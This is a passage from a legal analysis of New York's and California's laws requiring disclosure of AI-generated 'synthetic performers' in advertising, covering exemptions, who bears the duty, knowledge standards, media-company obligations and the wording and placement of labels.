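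The grammatical argument is weaker than it looks, because the drafters created the repetition by adding new adjectives before an old list without revising what followed. For the bus-shelter poster, the narrow reading seems better.

Online product photographs are a closer case. Suppose the company puts the same picture of the model on a large shopping site that also runs video advertisements. The videos make the site an advertising medium, so the company can't argue that it isn't one, as it could with the bus shelter. A photograph on a website is also easier to call a "digital communication" than a sheet of paper is. The company's remaining defense is that "audio, video, or audiovisual" limits "digital communication" too.

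Whether California's law covers still pictures remains open. No court has ruled on the question, and the committee analyses of SB 1050 restate the definition without mentioning posters or photographs. Jablon and Malouf observe that online retailers increasingly use generative AI for marketing content, but they do not discuss still pictures. Gusman's acne-cream example is poor evidence that the legislature meant to include them. Before-and-after pictures are usually photographs, so the bill's sponsor may have been thinking of photographs, but such pictures can also appear in a video, and Gusman was only one witness. If the law does cover still pictures, the model on the poster is prominent, because she is in the foreground and illustrates the product.

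### Trailers and other promotion for expressive works

Both states exempt advertisements for expressive works, such as films, television programs and video games, as long as the advertisement uses the synthetic performer in a way "consistent with its use" in the work being promoted. Neither law requires the work itself to carry a label.

If Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated "actress", played a detective in a film, a trailer showing her investigating the crime would need no label in New York or California. Croke Fairchild says that a character carried from a film into its trailer in the same role easily fits the exemption. The trailer need not copy the film exactly, since the condition concerns how the advertisement uses the performer. It would probably still be exempt if it included a scene that the director later cut.

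The exemption may not apply when the advertisement uses the character differently from the film. For example, the detective might turn to the camera, in character, and urge viewers to buy tickets, which she never does in the film. Croke Fairchild warns that a character in a different promotional context may not qualify. If she recommends the face cream, the exemption does not apply, because the advertisement is for the cream and not for the film.

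A performer who appears only in the advertising is another difficulty. Suppose a studio makes a film with human actors and promotes it with AI-generated moviegoers who rave about it outside a theater. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Enacts AI Advertising Disclosure Law Focused on 'Synthetic Performers'* says that such advertising "may raise different questions". The statutory text supports a firmer answer, that the studio should label the moviegoers. They aren't in the film, so their use in the advertisement can't be consistent with their use in the film.

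Loeb & Loeb also raises branded content, such as a ten-minute drama that the cream company pays for and whose AI-generated heroine keeps a jar on her dresser. The firm thinks the need for a disclosure may depend on whether the drama is an expressive work or an advertisement for the brand. It could be both. The exemption covers advertisements *for* expressive works but does not mention advertisements that are themselves expressive works, so a trailer for the drama would have a better claim to the exemption than the drama itself.

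California's list of similar works includes audio works, while New York's includes only audiovisual ones. In California, a radio spot for an audio drama can therefore use the drama's AI-generated narrator without a label. The same spot needs no label in New York because the law has a general exemption for audio advertisements.

### Translation and accessibility

Both statutes exempt AI used "solely" to translate a human performer from the disclosure requirement. The law firm Croke Fairchild reads New York's exemption narrowly and expects advertisers to misapply it. Dubbing or subtitling a real actor's speech qualifies. In the firm's view, software that also redraws the actor's mouth to match the new language does not clearly qualify, because it changes the visual performance.

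However, an advertisement that loses the exemption needs a label only if it contains a synthetic performer. An actor whose mouth has been altered usually remains recognizable, and so does not count as one. New York's exemption may therefore make little practical difference to ordinary video dubbing of a well-known actor. California's exemption matters more, because a voice alone can be a synthetic performer there. Without the exemption, a Spanish dub in an invented AI voice could need a label.

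"Solely" also applies to different tools in each state. New York's exemption refers to "artificial intelligence", which the statute defines to include systems that only make predictions or decisions. On a literal reading, an advertiser who dubs an actor with AI and corrects the colors with an AI tool would lose the exemption, because they have used AI for more than translation. California counts only generative AI, so ordinary color correction would not affect the exemption there. But on a literal reading, the advertiser would lose California's exemption too if they also used an image generator to make the bathroom behind the actor, even though a generated bathroom alone needs no label.

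California's exemption also covers "other accessibility features". In their June letter, TechNet and its allies gave audio descriptions, sign-language overlays and better captions as examples. Captions don't need an exemption because they contain no performer. An AI-generated sign-language interpreter does need one if it looks entirely human, because it provides the commercial message by signing the sales pitch. California exempts the interpreter if accessibility is the only use of generative AI in the advertisement. The exemption would not apply if the interpreter were signing the words of the AI-generated spokeswoman in the first advertisement.

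New York's law has no exemption for accessibility, so the same interpreter might need a label there. The advertiser's best argument would be that she translates a human performer. Sign languages are languages, so the exemption for translation fits reasonably well if a real actor speaks the words she signs, but it would not help if the words appeared only as text on the screen.

Under the June version of SB 1050, SB 1146 would have applied instead to synthetic performers who play health care providers and promote health products, if both bills had become law. The final act has no such exception, so an AI-generated dermatologist who recommends a skin cream needs a label under section 17610, like any other prominent synthetic performer.

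### Advertisements that need no label but may still mislead

An advertisement that section 17610 does not cover can still break California's general advertising law. The section states that it does not limit rights or remedies under the False Advertising Law, the Unfair Competition Law or any other law on deceptive business practices. New York's statute also leaves rights under other laws unchanged.

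Section 17610 doesn't cover the animated woman in the fifth advertisement because nobody used generative AI to make her. But if she says the cream cleared up her rash in a week, when she never had a rash, viewers may well take her for a satisfied customer. Her claim can violate the False Advertising Law whatever software the animators used. The same applies to the poster if it shows the model's skin before and after a treatment that never took place.

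If the animated woman only holds up the jar and gives its price, the general law is much less likely to apply, because everything she says is true. Friedlander told legislators that an unlabeled synthetic performer is "by its very nature untrue and deceptive". California would have had little need for section 17610 if courts had already accepted that view.

An advertisement in which an AI-generated "customer" praises a product can violate federal law even with a proper disclosure. Croke Fairchild points to a Federal Trade Commission rule that prohibits fabricated consumer testimonials.

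## Who must disclose, what they must know, and what media companies must do

Several businesses are usually involved in an advertisement, and neither law makes all of them responsible for the label. New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Advertisements* (2025), applies to people who deal in "any property or service" and make an advertisement for it. California's rule, in the text that GovBuddy reproduces, applies to "any person" who creates an unlabeled advertisement and causes its publication, regardless of what that person sells.

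### Brands, agencies, producers and influencers

If the face-cream company's own staff make the first test advertisement, the company must label it in both states. Law firms disagree about whether New York's law also covers an outside agency that makes the advertisement. ArentFox Schiff thinks the words "produces or creates" could presumably include agencies as well as advertisers. Croke Fairchild points out that the advertisement must be for "any such" property or service, which means the property or service that the person deals in. On this reading, the law would not cover the agency, because it deals in advertising rather than face cream. The second reading fits the grammar better, and ArentFox Schiff does not discuss the words "any such".

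Under that reading, if the agency did all the creative work, the company might argue that it didn't produce or create the advertisement either, which could leave nobody required to add a label. The 1965 rule on dealers, in the same section of the statute, covers anyone who makes an advertisement or "causes, directly or indirectly" its making, but the new rule has no such words. Still, a court would probably treat a company that commissions, approves and pays for an advertisement as its producer, since otherwise any company could avoid the law by hiring an agency.

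The dealer rule also contains a phrase that might extend the disclosure rule to agencies after all. It applies to any person or firm "or agent or employee thereof, hereinafter called person". The disclosure rule comes later in the statute, so if "hereinafter" extends that far, an agency could be a "person" because it is the company's agent. This probably reads too much into an old phrase. The section had no later subdivisions when the legislature wrote that phrase. The first print of the 2025 bill, published by the New York State Senate, also mentioned agents and employees separately in the disclosure rule, which would have been unnecessary if "person" already included them.

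California's section 17610 joins creating an advertisement and publishing it with the word "and," so only a business that takes part in both has a duty to label. An agency that makes the advertisement and books its time on the streaming service must label it. A freelance producer who generates the spokeswoman and delivers the file usually has no duty to label, because the producer plays no part in publishing. A media buyer who books the time but creates nothing has no duty either.

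Read literally, "and" could also exempt the company and its agency. If the agency makes the advertisement and the company books the time itself, neither has both created and disseminated it. The history of the wording makes this reading unlikely to succeed. The February bill made it unlawful to "use or cause to be used" an undisclosed synthetic performer in creating or disseminating an advertisement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *False advertising* (2026) set out the present wording in April, along with other amendments addressing complaints about broadcasters' liability. If "and" was meant to protect businesses that only carry advertisements, a court can treat the company that commissioned an advertisement as its creator without defeating that purpose.

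The June version exempted any entity that "creates or causes the creation of" a health advertisement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *False advertising* (2026). Legislators had no reason to exempt businesses that merely cause an advertisement's creation unless they thought the main rule applied to them. The company could reply that the drafters used "causes the creation of" in the exception but not in the main rule, which suggests they left it out deliberately. The first inference seems stronger, though the clause did not survive into the final act.

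The legislative summaries could also mislead readers about the word "and". In May, the opening digest of the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *False advertising* (2026) described the bill as applying to a person who would "create or publish" an unlabeled advertisement. That wording would give a media buyer a duty to disclose, but the bill's actual wording was "create and cause to be published", as the same analysis reports later.

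Paid influencers are the clearest example of California's broader coverage. An influencer who generates and posts a clip of a synthetic woman recommending the cream has created an advertisement and published it on an online platform. The influencer must label it, even if they don't sell the cream. In New York, an influencer who sells only promotion is in the same position as an agency and probably has no duty to disclose, but one who sells the cream from an online shop has that duty. An influencer who earns a commission on each jar is harder to classify because New York's statute does not define "dealing in" property.

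The company's own legal position depends on how much it contributed. It produced the advertisement if it gave the influencer the finished clip, but if it only sent a jar of the product and paid a fee, it can plausibly argue in either state that it created nothing.

The same distinction applies to virtual influencers. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a press account of Lil' Miquela, a computer-generated character run by a team at the technology company Dapper Labs. She has appeared in campaigns for Calvin Klein and Prada. The retailer Magalu, by contrast, uses Lu as the voice of its own business. If both figures meet the definition of a synthetic performer, New York's rule covers a retailer that uses such a figure to sell its own goods, on either law firm's reading. The rule probably doesn't cover a technology company that lends one to a fashion house, but California requires that company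 to label the advertisement if it makes and posts it itself.

| Who | Must label in New York? | Must label in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Brand that makes its own advertisement | Yes, if it knows | Yes |
| Brand that hires an agency | Probably, if it knows | Probably |
| Agency that makes and places the advertisement | Probably not, but law firms disagree | Yes |
| Freelance producer who only delivers the file | Probably not | Probably not |
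| Influencer who makes and posts the advertisement | Only if the influencer also sells the product | Yes |

### Actual knowledge in New York

New York requires an advertiser to disclose a synthetic performer only if the advertiser "has actual knowledge" of it, not if the advertiser merely could have found out easily.

Suppose the agency delivers the first test advertisement without telling the company that the spokeswoman is AI-generated, and everyone at the company takes her for an actor. According to ArentFox Schiff, the company is not liable in New York. The agency knows she is AI-generated, but on the better reading of the statute it has no duty to disclose, so the advertisement can run in New York unlabeled without anyone breaking the law. If ArentFox Schiff is right that the law covers agencies, the agency would be liable.

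The original bill would have prevented this result because its duty applied where the person "or agent or employee thereof" had actual knowledge. An agency acting for the company is plausibly its agent, so the agency's knowledge would have been enough. The amended bill dropped those words, and the legislature enacted that version.

The deletion helps a company whose agency didn't tell it about a synthetic performer, but its effect on employees is less certain. For example, a marketing assistant might hear on a call that the spokeswoman came from a video generator and tell nobody. Croke Fairchild says it is unresolved whose knowledge counts. Employees' knowledge must sometimes count, because a corporation can know things only through people. A court might count only what employees responsible for the advertisement knew, or it might apply the general rule that a company knows what its staff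 learn in doing their jobs. That rule often covers outside agents too, so the state could still argue that the agency's knowledge belongs to the company, though it would be asking the court to restore words that legislators had removed.

A company may also learn that an advertisement uses a synthetic performer after it has started running, perhaps from a viewer's complaint or an invoice that lists a video generator. The statute doesn't specify when the company must know. The company can't label past broadcasts, but if it keeps running the advertisement, it can no longer claim that it didn't know. Croke Fairchild advises clients to check their current advertisements before future campaigns.

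New York's knowledge requirement is about knowing that the performer is synthetic, not knowing the law. At the June hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Assemblymember Carl DeMaio worried about people who use AI and are "not aware of every darn" law and regulation. New York's requirement would not help them. A shop owner who generates a smiling customer for an online advertisement knows the customer is artificial, even if they have never heard of section 396-b.

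### Whether California requires any knowledge

Section 17610 does not mention knowledge. The silent agency in the example is liable in California because it made and placed the advertisement. The company is probably liable too, even though it was deceived, if a court treats it as a creator.

Section 17610 provides that a violation "constitutes a violation of Section 17500". That older section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17500*, covers statements that the advertiser knows, or "by the exercise of reasonable care" should know, are untrue or misleading. The company could argue that section 17610 must also require at least this degree of fault, since nobody can violate section 17500 without it.

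The word "constitutes" counts against this argument because it suggests that an unlabeled advertisement is enough, without separate proof of everything section 17500 requires. The knowledge standard also fits the new rule badly. It concerns whether an advertiser should have known that a statement was misleading, while section 17610 requires a label even if every statement in the advertisement is true.

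Reason Foundation's comments on an earlier version of SB 1050 give the company some support. The foundation said the bill treated the missing disclosure "as within the reach of existing false advertising standards" rather than redefining deception. If the legislature only meant to apply existing standards to a new kind of omission, the existing standard of care might apply too. But the foundation was describing the bill's general approach and did not discuss knowledge.

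In a civil case, the argument may not matter, because a plaintiff can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoting a 2015 appeal decision, explains that this law covers anything that is a business practice and "at the same time is forbidden by law". Section 17610 itself forbids the unlabeled advertisement, so a plaintiff need not rely on section 17500. False advertising is also a form of unfair competition, as the Supreme Court of California noted in a case about food advertising. The "should be known" standard could limit a claim based on false advertising, but a plaintiff would probably choose the simpler claim, based on section 17610.

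The Unfair Competition Law doesn't seem to add a knowledge requirement. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists the "willfulness" of the misconduct as one factor in setting a civil penalty, which would make little sense if only willful violations could be penalized.

The standard is more likely to matter in a criminal case. A violation of section 17500 is a misdemeanor, and the last section of SB 1050 states that the act creates a crime or changes the definition of one. Courts are often reluctant to read a criminal statute as punishing people who neither knew the relevant facts nor had reason to know them. A judge who shared this reluctance could apply the standard already in section 17500.

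Even then, the standard would help few advertisers. The company could have learned the truth by asking its agency one question, so it would struggle to show reasonable care if it never asked. It would have a good defense if it asked and the agency lied.

The bill's opponents assumed that honest mistakes would count as violations. In April, the Motion Picture Association cited New York's actual-knowledge requirement as a model, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *False advertising* (2026). In June, TechNet asked for a safe harbor that would protect a business from liability if it had made a "reasonable, documented good-faith determination" that it did not need a label. Its witness, Robert Boykin, told the Assembly committee that a "single inadvertent error" could lead to a private lawsuit. The legislature did not add a safe harbor.

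### Records and contracts

Croke Fairchild warns that careful record-keeping can give an advertiser the knowledge that triggers New York's duty to disclose. Suppose the face-cream company requires its agency to list the tools and prompts behind every advertisement, and the list for the first test advertisement shows that a video generator made the spokeswoman. Once the person in charge of the campaign reads the list, the company knows and must label the advertisement. A competitor that never asks for such lists may never learn that its advertisements use synthetic performers, and so may never have to label them. The company could argue that it never read the list, but a court may have little sympathy for an advertiser that collected the facts and ignored them.

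Croke Fairchild still recommends keeping records. It says that deliberate ignorance is hard to defend in court, that advertisers need the same records to show that an exemption applies, and that related laws impose duties that do not depend on knowledge. California's law will be one of them from January. A company that advertises in both states and avoids asking questions may gain a defense in New York, but it stays exposed in California without records to help it. New York's incentive not to ask is therefore strongest for companies that do not advertise in California.

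Law firms recommend different kinds of records. Jablon and Malouf suggest a searchable inventory of digital assets that may need a disclosure. Croke Fairchild recommends keeping creative briefs, prompts and suppliers' statements, but advises against an "undifferentiated archive". It warns that an advertiser that saves everything without reviewing it accumulates evidence of what it could have known, but is no closer to deciding about labels.

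Contracts cannot cancel a duty that either statute places on the company, but they can decide who does the work and who pays for a mistake. Croke Fairchild suggests requiring agencies to identify artificial people in what they deliver, keep records of how they made them, and compensate the advertiser if a label is missing. It also suggests that the contract specify who keeps the label in place in each version of an advertisement. An agency might, for example, lose the label when cutting a 30-second video to six seconds.

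The clauses would work differently in the two states. If the agency falsely promised that its advertisement contained no synthetic performer, the promise would be evidence in New York that the company did not know about the performer. In California, the promise would not free the company from liability, but the company could use it to seek to recover its losses from the agency. But if a clause makes the agency report any synthetic performer, the report gives the company the knowledge that triggers its duty in New York. A promise of compensation covers only what the agency or freelancer can pay.

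Influencers need closer supervision because they often publish without an agency. Croke Fairchild recommends training them, approving AI-generated content before they post it, and reserving the right to check posts and require corrections. But approving content creates legal risk for the company. A company that reviews a clip and asks for changes may learn that the performer is synthetic, and it begins to look like one of the advertisement's creators.

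### Media companies in New York

New York's law exempts "any medium used for advertising" that publishes or disseminates an unlabeled advertisement, regardless of what the medium knows. Its examples include newspapers, billboards, streaming services, and cable systems.

The first version of the bill was stricter on media companies. A company would have lost its protection after receiving written notice that an advertisement contained a synthetic performer. It would then have had up to five days, or as soon as practical, to stop running the advertisement or add the disclosure. The bill would also have barred media companies from removing or altering an existing disclosure. The legislature enacted neither provision, but Croke Fairchild says several published summaries still describe the old text.

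As a result, a streaming service in New York may keep showing the first test advertisement even after an actor sends it proof that the spokeswoman is artificial. A website that crops the label out of a picture also seems to be exempt. The company that supplied the labeled picture could fairly say it had made the disclosure, so possibly nobody would be liable for the version readers saw.

The exemption protects a medium only when it carries other people's advertisements. If the streaming service promotes its own subscriptions with an AI-generated family, it is an advertiser. Croke Fairchild warns that this matters for online platforms and retail media networks (advertising businesses run by retailers) when they create advertisements themselves. A television station that makes a commercial for a local car dealer is closer to an agency than to an advertiser, since it doesn't sell the cars.

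### California's court-order duty

California gives media companies a limited duty instead of a complete exemption. The February bill covered the "dissemination" of advertisements, which worried the companies that carry them. The Motion Picture Association told the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee that a streaming service could not police advertisements it had not made, partly because synthetic figures may be too realistic to detect. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, CalBroadband, which represents cable companies, said that distributors cannot see how an advertiser produced its content.

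The Motion Picture Association also pointed to section 17502, an existing exception to the False Advertising Law. It protects broadcasters and publishers that carry a misleading advertisement in good faith and without knowing that it is misleading. Under a similar rule, a complaint from an actor or a customer might have been enough to end the protection. Ashby agreed to something more favorable to the industry, under which a carrier has no duty until a court has acted. The final procedure has four steps:

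1. A court issues an order finding that the advertisement violates "this chapter" or forbidding its creator to publish it.
2. Someone serves the media company with the order and with enough information to identify the advertisement.
3. The company removes the advertisement, disables access to it or stops showing it in California, "as soon as commercially reasonable and technically feasible".
4. The company stops accepting payment for further dissemination of the advertisement.

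The first step can happen before a final judgment. The act expressly includes injunctions under section 527 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which governs temporary restraining orders and preliminary injunctions. A streaming service might therefore have to remove the first test advertisement before any trial about the label.

The words "this chapter" may also cover more than the drafters intended, because the chapter contains the whole False Advertising Law as well as section 17610. If the company labeled its spokeswoman properly but had her falsely claim that the cream cures eczema, a court order against that claim would find a violation of the chapter. Because the advertisement contains a synthetic performer, the streaming service would then have to remove it. The Legislative Counsel's digest describes a narrower duty, which arises when a court order finds a violation of "the bill's provisions".

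The third step has no fixed deadline, whereas New York's abandoned draft allowed five days. It applies only in California, so a service that can show different advertisements in different states may keep running this advertisement elsewhere. The fourth step lacks the words "in this state", so on a literal reading the service could keep showing the advertisement in Nevada but could not accept money for it. The drafters probably meant the two steps to cover the same territory.

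The act excludes any entity that is "not capable" of removing an advertisement or stopping its further spread. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded Ashby's promise to keep working on an exemption for broadcasters that cannot control what they carry. By June, the exclusion was in the bill, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that it protects service providers that act merely as conduits. It would likely cover an internet provider that carries a video stream but cannot pick out one advertisement from it. A cable company that relays a network's channel might also qualify, depending on its equipment and its control over the commercials.

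These changes resolved much of the industry's concern. In August, TechNet (2026) and its allies thanked legislators for having "appropriately limited liability for distribution channels", although they warned that the bill exposed "advertisers and media" to lawsuits. Media companies can still be sued if they create unlabeled advertisements themselves or ignore a court order. Their duty to act on an order may seldom matter, because someone must first sue the creator and win the order, and many advertising campaigns end within weeks.

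### Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content someone else provided. New York's law states that it does not limit or enlarge this protection. That provision has little practical effect for websites that only carry advertisements, because the law already exempts them.

SB 1050 does not mention section 230, but the federal law applies regardless. Companies would most likely use it to challenge the removal duty. At an April hearing on another California bill, SB 1142, a representative of the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that platforms would have to remove digital replicas after individual reports "rather than a court's determination". He also argued that SB 1142 appeared to conflict with section 230, according to a CalMatters transcript.

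SB 1050 avoids the first objection by requiring a court order, but that may not avoid the second. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a divided California Supreme Court rejected an order requiring the review site Yelp to remove a user's posts, and the lead opinion relied on section 230. A platform that received an order about the face-cream advertisement could make the same argument. California could defend the ban on accepting payment more easily, because it concerns the platform's own business dealings. Television stations and printed magazines could not use the section 230 argument for their broadcasts and print editions, since the law protects only online services.

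### Advertisements made in other states

The geographical reach of New York's law is unclear. The old dealer rule applies to advertisements placed before the public "in this state", but the disclosure rule omits that phrase. ArentFox Schiff advises advertisers to assume the law covers any advertisement New York consumers can see, wherever the advertiser is based. Since advertisers cannot always keep an online advertisement out of one state, the firm thinks the law could become a national standard for some kinds of advertising. Croke Fairchild also recommends treating national campaigns as covered, but it considers the question open and says the text does not support a rule for "every campaign everywhere".

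If a Texas company shows the first test advertisement to streaming customers across the country, New Yorkers see it, and the law's purpose of informing consumers applies to them. If the company shows it only in Texas, New York has no obvious interest. An advertisement that a New York company makes in the state but runs only in Ohio is a harder case. The disclosure rule mentions producing and creating, which both happen in New York, so a literal reading could cover the advertisement, but the law's consumer-protection purpose suggests that it shouldn't.

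California's February bill covered the creation or dissemination of an advertisement "in this state", but the April rewrite removed those words from the main duty, and they now appear only in the provisions on media companies. One of these defines an advertising medium as an entity that carries advertisements "to consumers in this state". The main duty applies only to advertisements published in such a medium, so the Texas company's national streaming advertisement needs a label, but a spot on a Texas radio station with no listeners in California does not.

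The definition depends on the medium's audience, not the audience for a particular advertisement. If a national streaming service shows the company's video only in Texas, the company has still published it in a medium that serves Californians. But a court would probably not apply the new rule to that video, because section 17500, to which the rule is tied, covers only statements made to the public in California and statements sent from California to the public elsewhere. Those limits would still include a video that a Los Angeles company sends to viewers in Texas.

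## What the disclosure must say and how it must appear

The written label "this performance features a synthetic performer" probably satisfies both laws if viewers can easily see and read it. The phrase comes from California's statute, and it also discloses what New York's law requires. Looser labels such as "created with AI" are risky in New York and probably inadequate in California.

### New York's standard

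New York's rule, as published by the State Senate, does not define "conspicuously" or require any particular wording, type size or position. Neumann contrasts the rule with consumer protection laws that define the word by font size or closeness to the relevant claim.

The disclosure must be in the advertisement, so a notice on the company's website is not enough, however large it is. The advertiser must also disclose that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer, not just that AI helped make it. Viewers could take the more general statement, even if true, to refer to the music or the background.

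The state's Attorney General could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance, but Croke Fairchild knew of none as of August 31, 2026, nearly twelve weeks after the rule took effect. The firm warns that no particular wording guarantees compliance until the Attorney General or a court interprets the word.

### California's standard

California regulates both the appearance of the label and its wording. Under the final text on GovBuddy, a clear and conspicuous disclosure is one that is "difficult to miss" and "easily understandable". A reasonable consumer must also "notice, read, and comprehend" it, taking into account the medium, format and context of the advertisement. The wording must be "substantially similar" to one of two model phrases:

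- "this performance features a synthetic performer"
- "no human performer is depicted"

Under the act, a disclosure "shall use" wording similar to these phrases. Jablon and Malouf present them as examples of acceptable language, which makes the rule sound looser than it is. A label in quite different words could therefore break the law even if it is large and legible. A model phrase could also break it if the type is tiny.

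It is unclear how far an advertiser may depart from the model phrases. "This ad features a synthetic performer" is surely close enough. "The woman in this video is not real" shares almost no words with either phrase but means nearly the same as the second. A court would probably accept it if it looked at the meaning, but might not if it compared the wording.

The act sets no type size, duration or position for the disclosure, and it doesn't specify whether the disclosure must be written or spoken. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April required the disclosure to appear "in close proximity to the synthetic performer" and to last long enough for a reasonable consumer to understand that the performer was not a real human being. Both conditions were still in the bill in May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, but the June amendments removed them.

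The industry had objected to a rigid rule, with TechNet complaining in its June letter of a "55-character text disclosure" on the face of every advertisement. The first model phrase was then exactly 55 characters long because it included the word "digital" before "performer". The final version has 47. TechNet overlooked the second phrase, which was in the bill from the start and has only 30 characters.

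Removing the two conditions gave advertisers more choice about where to put the label, but did not let them hide it. A company can now argue that a clear title card at the start of a video is enough, even though the spokeswoman has not yet appeared. It would have a much weaker argument for a line of text shown for half a second, because no reasonable consumer could read it.

The word "read" fits audio advertisements badly. It was in the February definition, and legislators kept it when they extended the bill to audio in June. Because the definition also takes the medium into account, a court would probably treat hearing a spoken disclosure as equivalent to reading a written one.

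### When the second model phrase is wrong

The fourth test advertisement shows a real actor doing all the talking in front of an AI-generated crowd, so "No human performer is depicted" would be false. Section 17610 appears to let advertisers use either phrase in any advertisement, but the company could not safely use that one here, because the act's findings describe the disclosure as "purely factual" and section 17500 forbids untrue advertising statements. The other phrase is true, although it might make viewers suspect that the actor is synthetic too. "The crowd in this performance features synthetic performers" would avoid that.

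The second phrase is true of the first advertisement, but it may not disclose what New York requires. It indicates that no human is present but doesn't mention a synthetic performer, and it would also be true of a photograph of a jar on a shelf. The company could reply that anyone who reads the phrase under an image of a lifelike woman will understand that she is artificial. That is a decent argument, but the company wouldn't need it if it used the first phrase.

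### The federal benchmark

Croke Fairchild recommends the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s "clear and conspicuous" standard as a practical benchmark for New York's law. The FTC enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, and its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is "difficult to miss" and "easily understandable by ordinary consumers". California's definition begins with nearly the same words, so its drafters probably borrowed the FTC's wording.

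The federal guides fill in much of what the state laws leave out:

- A written disclosure should stand out through its size, contrast, location and time on screen.
- A spoken one should have a volume, speed and cadence that ordinary consumers can easily follow.
- Online, the disclosure should be unavoidable.
- If the claim that calls for a disclosure is both seen and heard, the disclosure should be too.

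In the guides' examples, an influencer's disclosure is inadequate if readers must click a link labeled "more" to see it. Small white text on a light background is also inadequate in a post that lasts five seconds, even if the platform's own disclosure tool generates it. A label that works on a computer but not on a phone fails too. If a company aims a foreign-language advertisement at people who cannot understand English, the disclosure must be in that language. Croke Fairchild gives similar advice for New York campaigns aimed at people who do not speak English.

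These standards help an advertiser design a label, but neither state has adopted them. The guides are the FTC's interpretation of a federal statute and cover only endorsements and testimonials. The spokeswoman in the first test advertisement may not be an endorser under them. In one of the guides' examples, an announcer known to consumers only as a drug company's spokesperson praises a pain remedy on the company's behalf, and the FTC does not treat that praise as an endorsement.

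The federal standard also ties the need for disclosure to a particular claim. The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013), its guidance on digital advertising, tells advertisers to place the disclosure as close as possible to the "triggering claim". Under the two state laws, the duty arises from the performer's presence, even if the performer makes no claim. The nearest equivalent would be a label close to the performer, a requirement that California's legislators removed.

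A prosecutor in California could argue that the legislature copied the opening words of the FTC's standard because it wanted courts to follow the rest. The company could answer that the legislature copied only two phrases and left out the others, including "unavoidable". New York's statute uses only the word "conspicuously", so the federal guides are at most persuasive there.

### Candidate labels compared

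The table applies each wording to the first test advertisement, the video with the AI-generated spokeswoman. Every row except the last assumes that viewers can easily read the label.

| Label | Enough in New York? | Enough in California? |
|---|---|---|
| "This performance features a synthetic performer" | Yes | Yes |
| "No human performer is depicted" | Doubtful | Yes |
| "AI-generated performer" | Probably | Probably |
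| "AI-generated image" | Doubtful | Probably not |
| "Created with AI" | Probably not | No |
| Any wording behind a link | No | No |

Croke Fairchild suggests "AI-generated performer" as one of its possible disclosures for New York. The phrase refers to the performer and uses a term more people know than "synthetic". Whether it satisfies California's SB 1050 depends on whether a court would accept "AI-generated" as a substitute for "synthetic", which seems likely.

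The label "AI-generated image" does not make clear that the woman is synthetic, because such an image may show a real actress who licensed a copy of herself, or no person at all. The company could argue that viewers of a close-up will apply the label to the woman's face. That argument would help more in New York than in California, where the wording must resemble a phrase about a performer. "Created with AI" is an even weaker disclosure because it might refer only to the script.

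A label behind a link does not comply with New York's law because it is not conspicuous and arguably not in the advertisement. California's text does not expressly require the label inside the advertisement, so a prominent caption directly beside a video might qualify. But a label that appears only after a click is easy to miss because most people will never open it.

A platform's own AI label would not satisfy either law if it appeared only in an information panel such as Google's My Ad Center. Google Ads lets advertisers declare that they used AI, and the notice may then appear on the advertisement or only in an information panel, according to *AI disclosure in ads*, a blog post by the marketing agency Browser Media. Google's *AI Transparency in ads* lists New York among the places with disclosure rules and explains that users in some countries can open My Ad Center to learn more about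 an advertisement.

Even a visible platform label may have the wrong wording. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in journalism, lists Meta's "AI Info", TikTok's "AI-generated" and YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content". None mentions a performer, so an advertiser in California would need to add its own label.

An invisible mark cannot replace the disclosure either. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to embed machine-readable information in the content their systems generate. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that a 2026 amendment shifted the act's focus toward these embedded disclosures and away from visible ones. But a person watching the spokeswoman's video cannot see a mark made for software to read.

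### Labels for the test advertisements

The company could label the first advertisement "This performance features a synthetic performer, generated with AI." The label begins with California's phrase and discloses the synthetic performer as New York requires. The words "generated with AI" explain "synthetic performer," a term many viewers may not know. Croke Fairchild also suggests combining the statutory term with plain language.

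The safest course is to show the label near the spokeswoman in high-contrast text for as long as she is on screen, and to check that it is readable on a phone. Neither statute requires that much. Under the federal standard, an advertiser would also include a spoken disclosure, because the spokeswoman both appears and talks. That would take up airtime, and neither statute clearly requires it for a video.

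Under the federal guides, nothing else in the script should contradict the label. A label also does not excuse a false claim about the cream, because disclosures "cannot cure deception", according to BBB National Programs' *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*.

The podcast spot needs a label only in California, and the label has to be spoken. The model phrase, "This performance features a synthetic performer," works and takes about three seconds at an ordinary pace, or a fifth of a 15-second spot. Assemblymember McKinnor's "AI generated" takes one second but probably fails the wording rule, because it mentions neither a performer nor a human. "You are hearing a synthetic performer" is slightly shorter than the model phrase and seems close enough to it.

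The company should not use "no human performer is depicted" for the podcast, because a podcast depicts nobody, even when its voice is human. A note in the episode description would not help a listener who never opens it. The AI-generated voice can probably speak the disclosure, because the act does not specify who must say it. The hurried "paid for by" line that McKinnor offered as a comparison is a poor model if listeners cannot follow it.

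The fifth advertisement needs a label only in New York, and calling the woman in it "AI-generated" would be untrue. The label that Croke Fairchild considers most conservative would also be untrue here, because it describes the performers as "generated using artificial intelligence". An accurate label that follows New York's text is "This advertisement features a synthetic performer, animated by computer".

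The bus-shelter poster can carry the same label as the first advertisement, with "advertisement" in place of "performance". Its type must be legible from the street. *New York*, a help page from the advertising platform RollWorks, warns against 12-point type on a large billboard that people pass in a car or train.

### What advertisers in New York have done

There is little evidence of what wording New York advertisers have used since June. Just before the law took effect, Mon reported that some planned to use the term "synthetic performer" and others a more familiar one, such as "AI-generated image". The more familiar wording is the weaker disclosure in both states.

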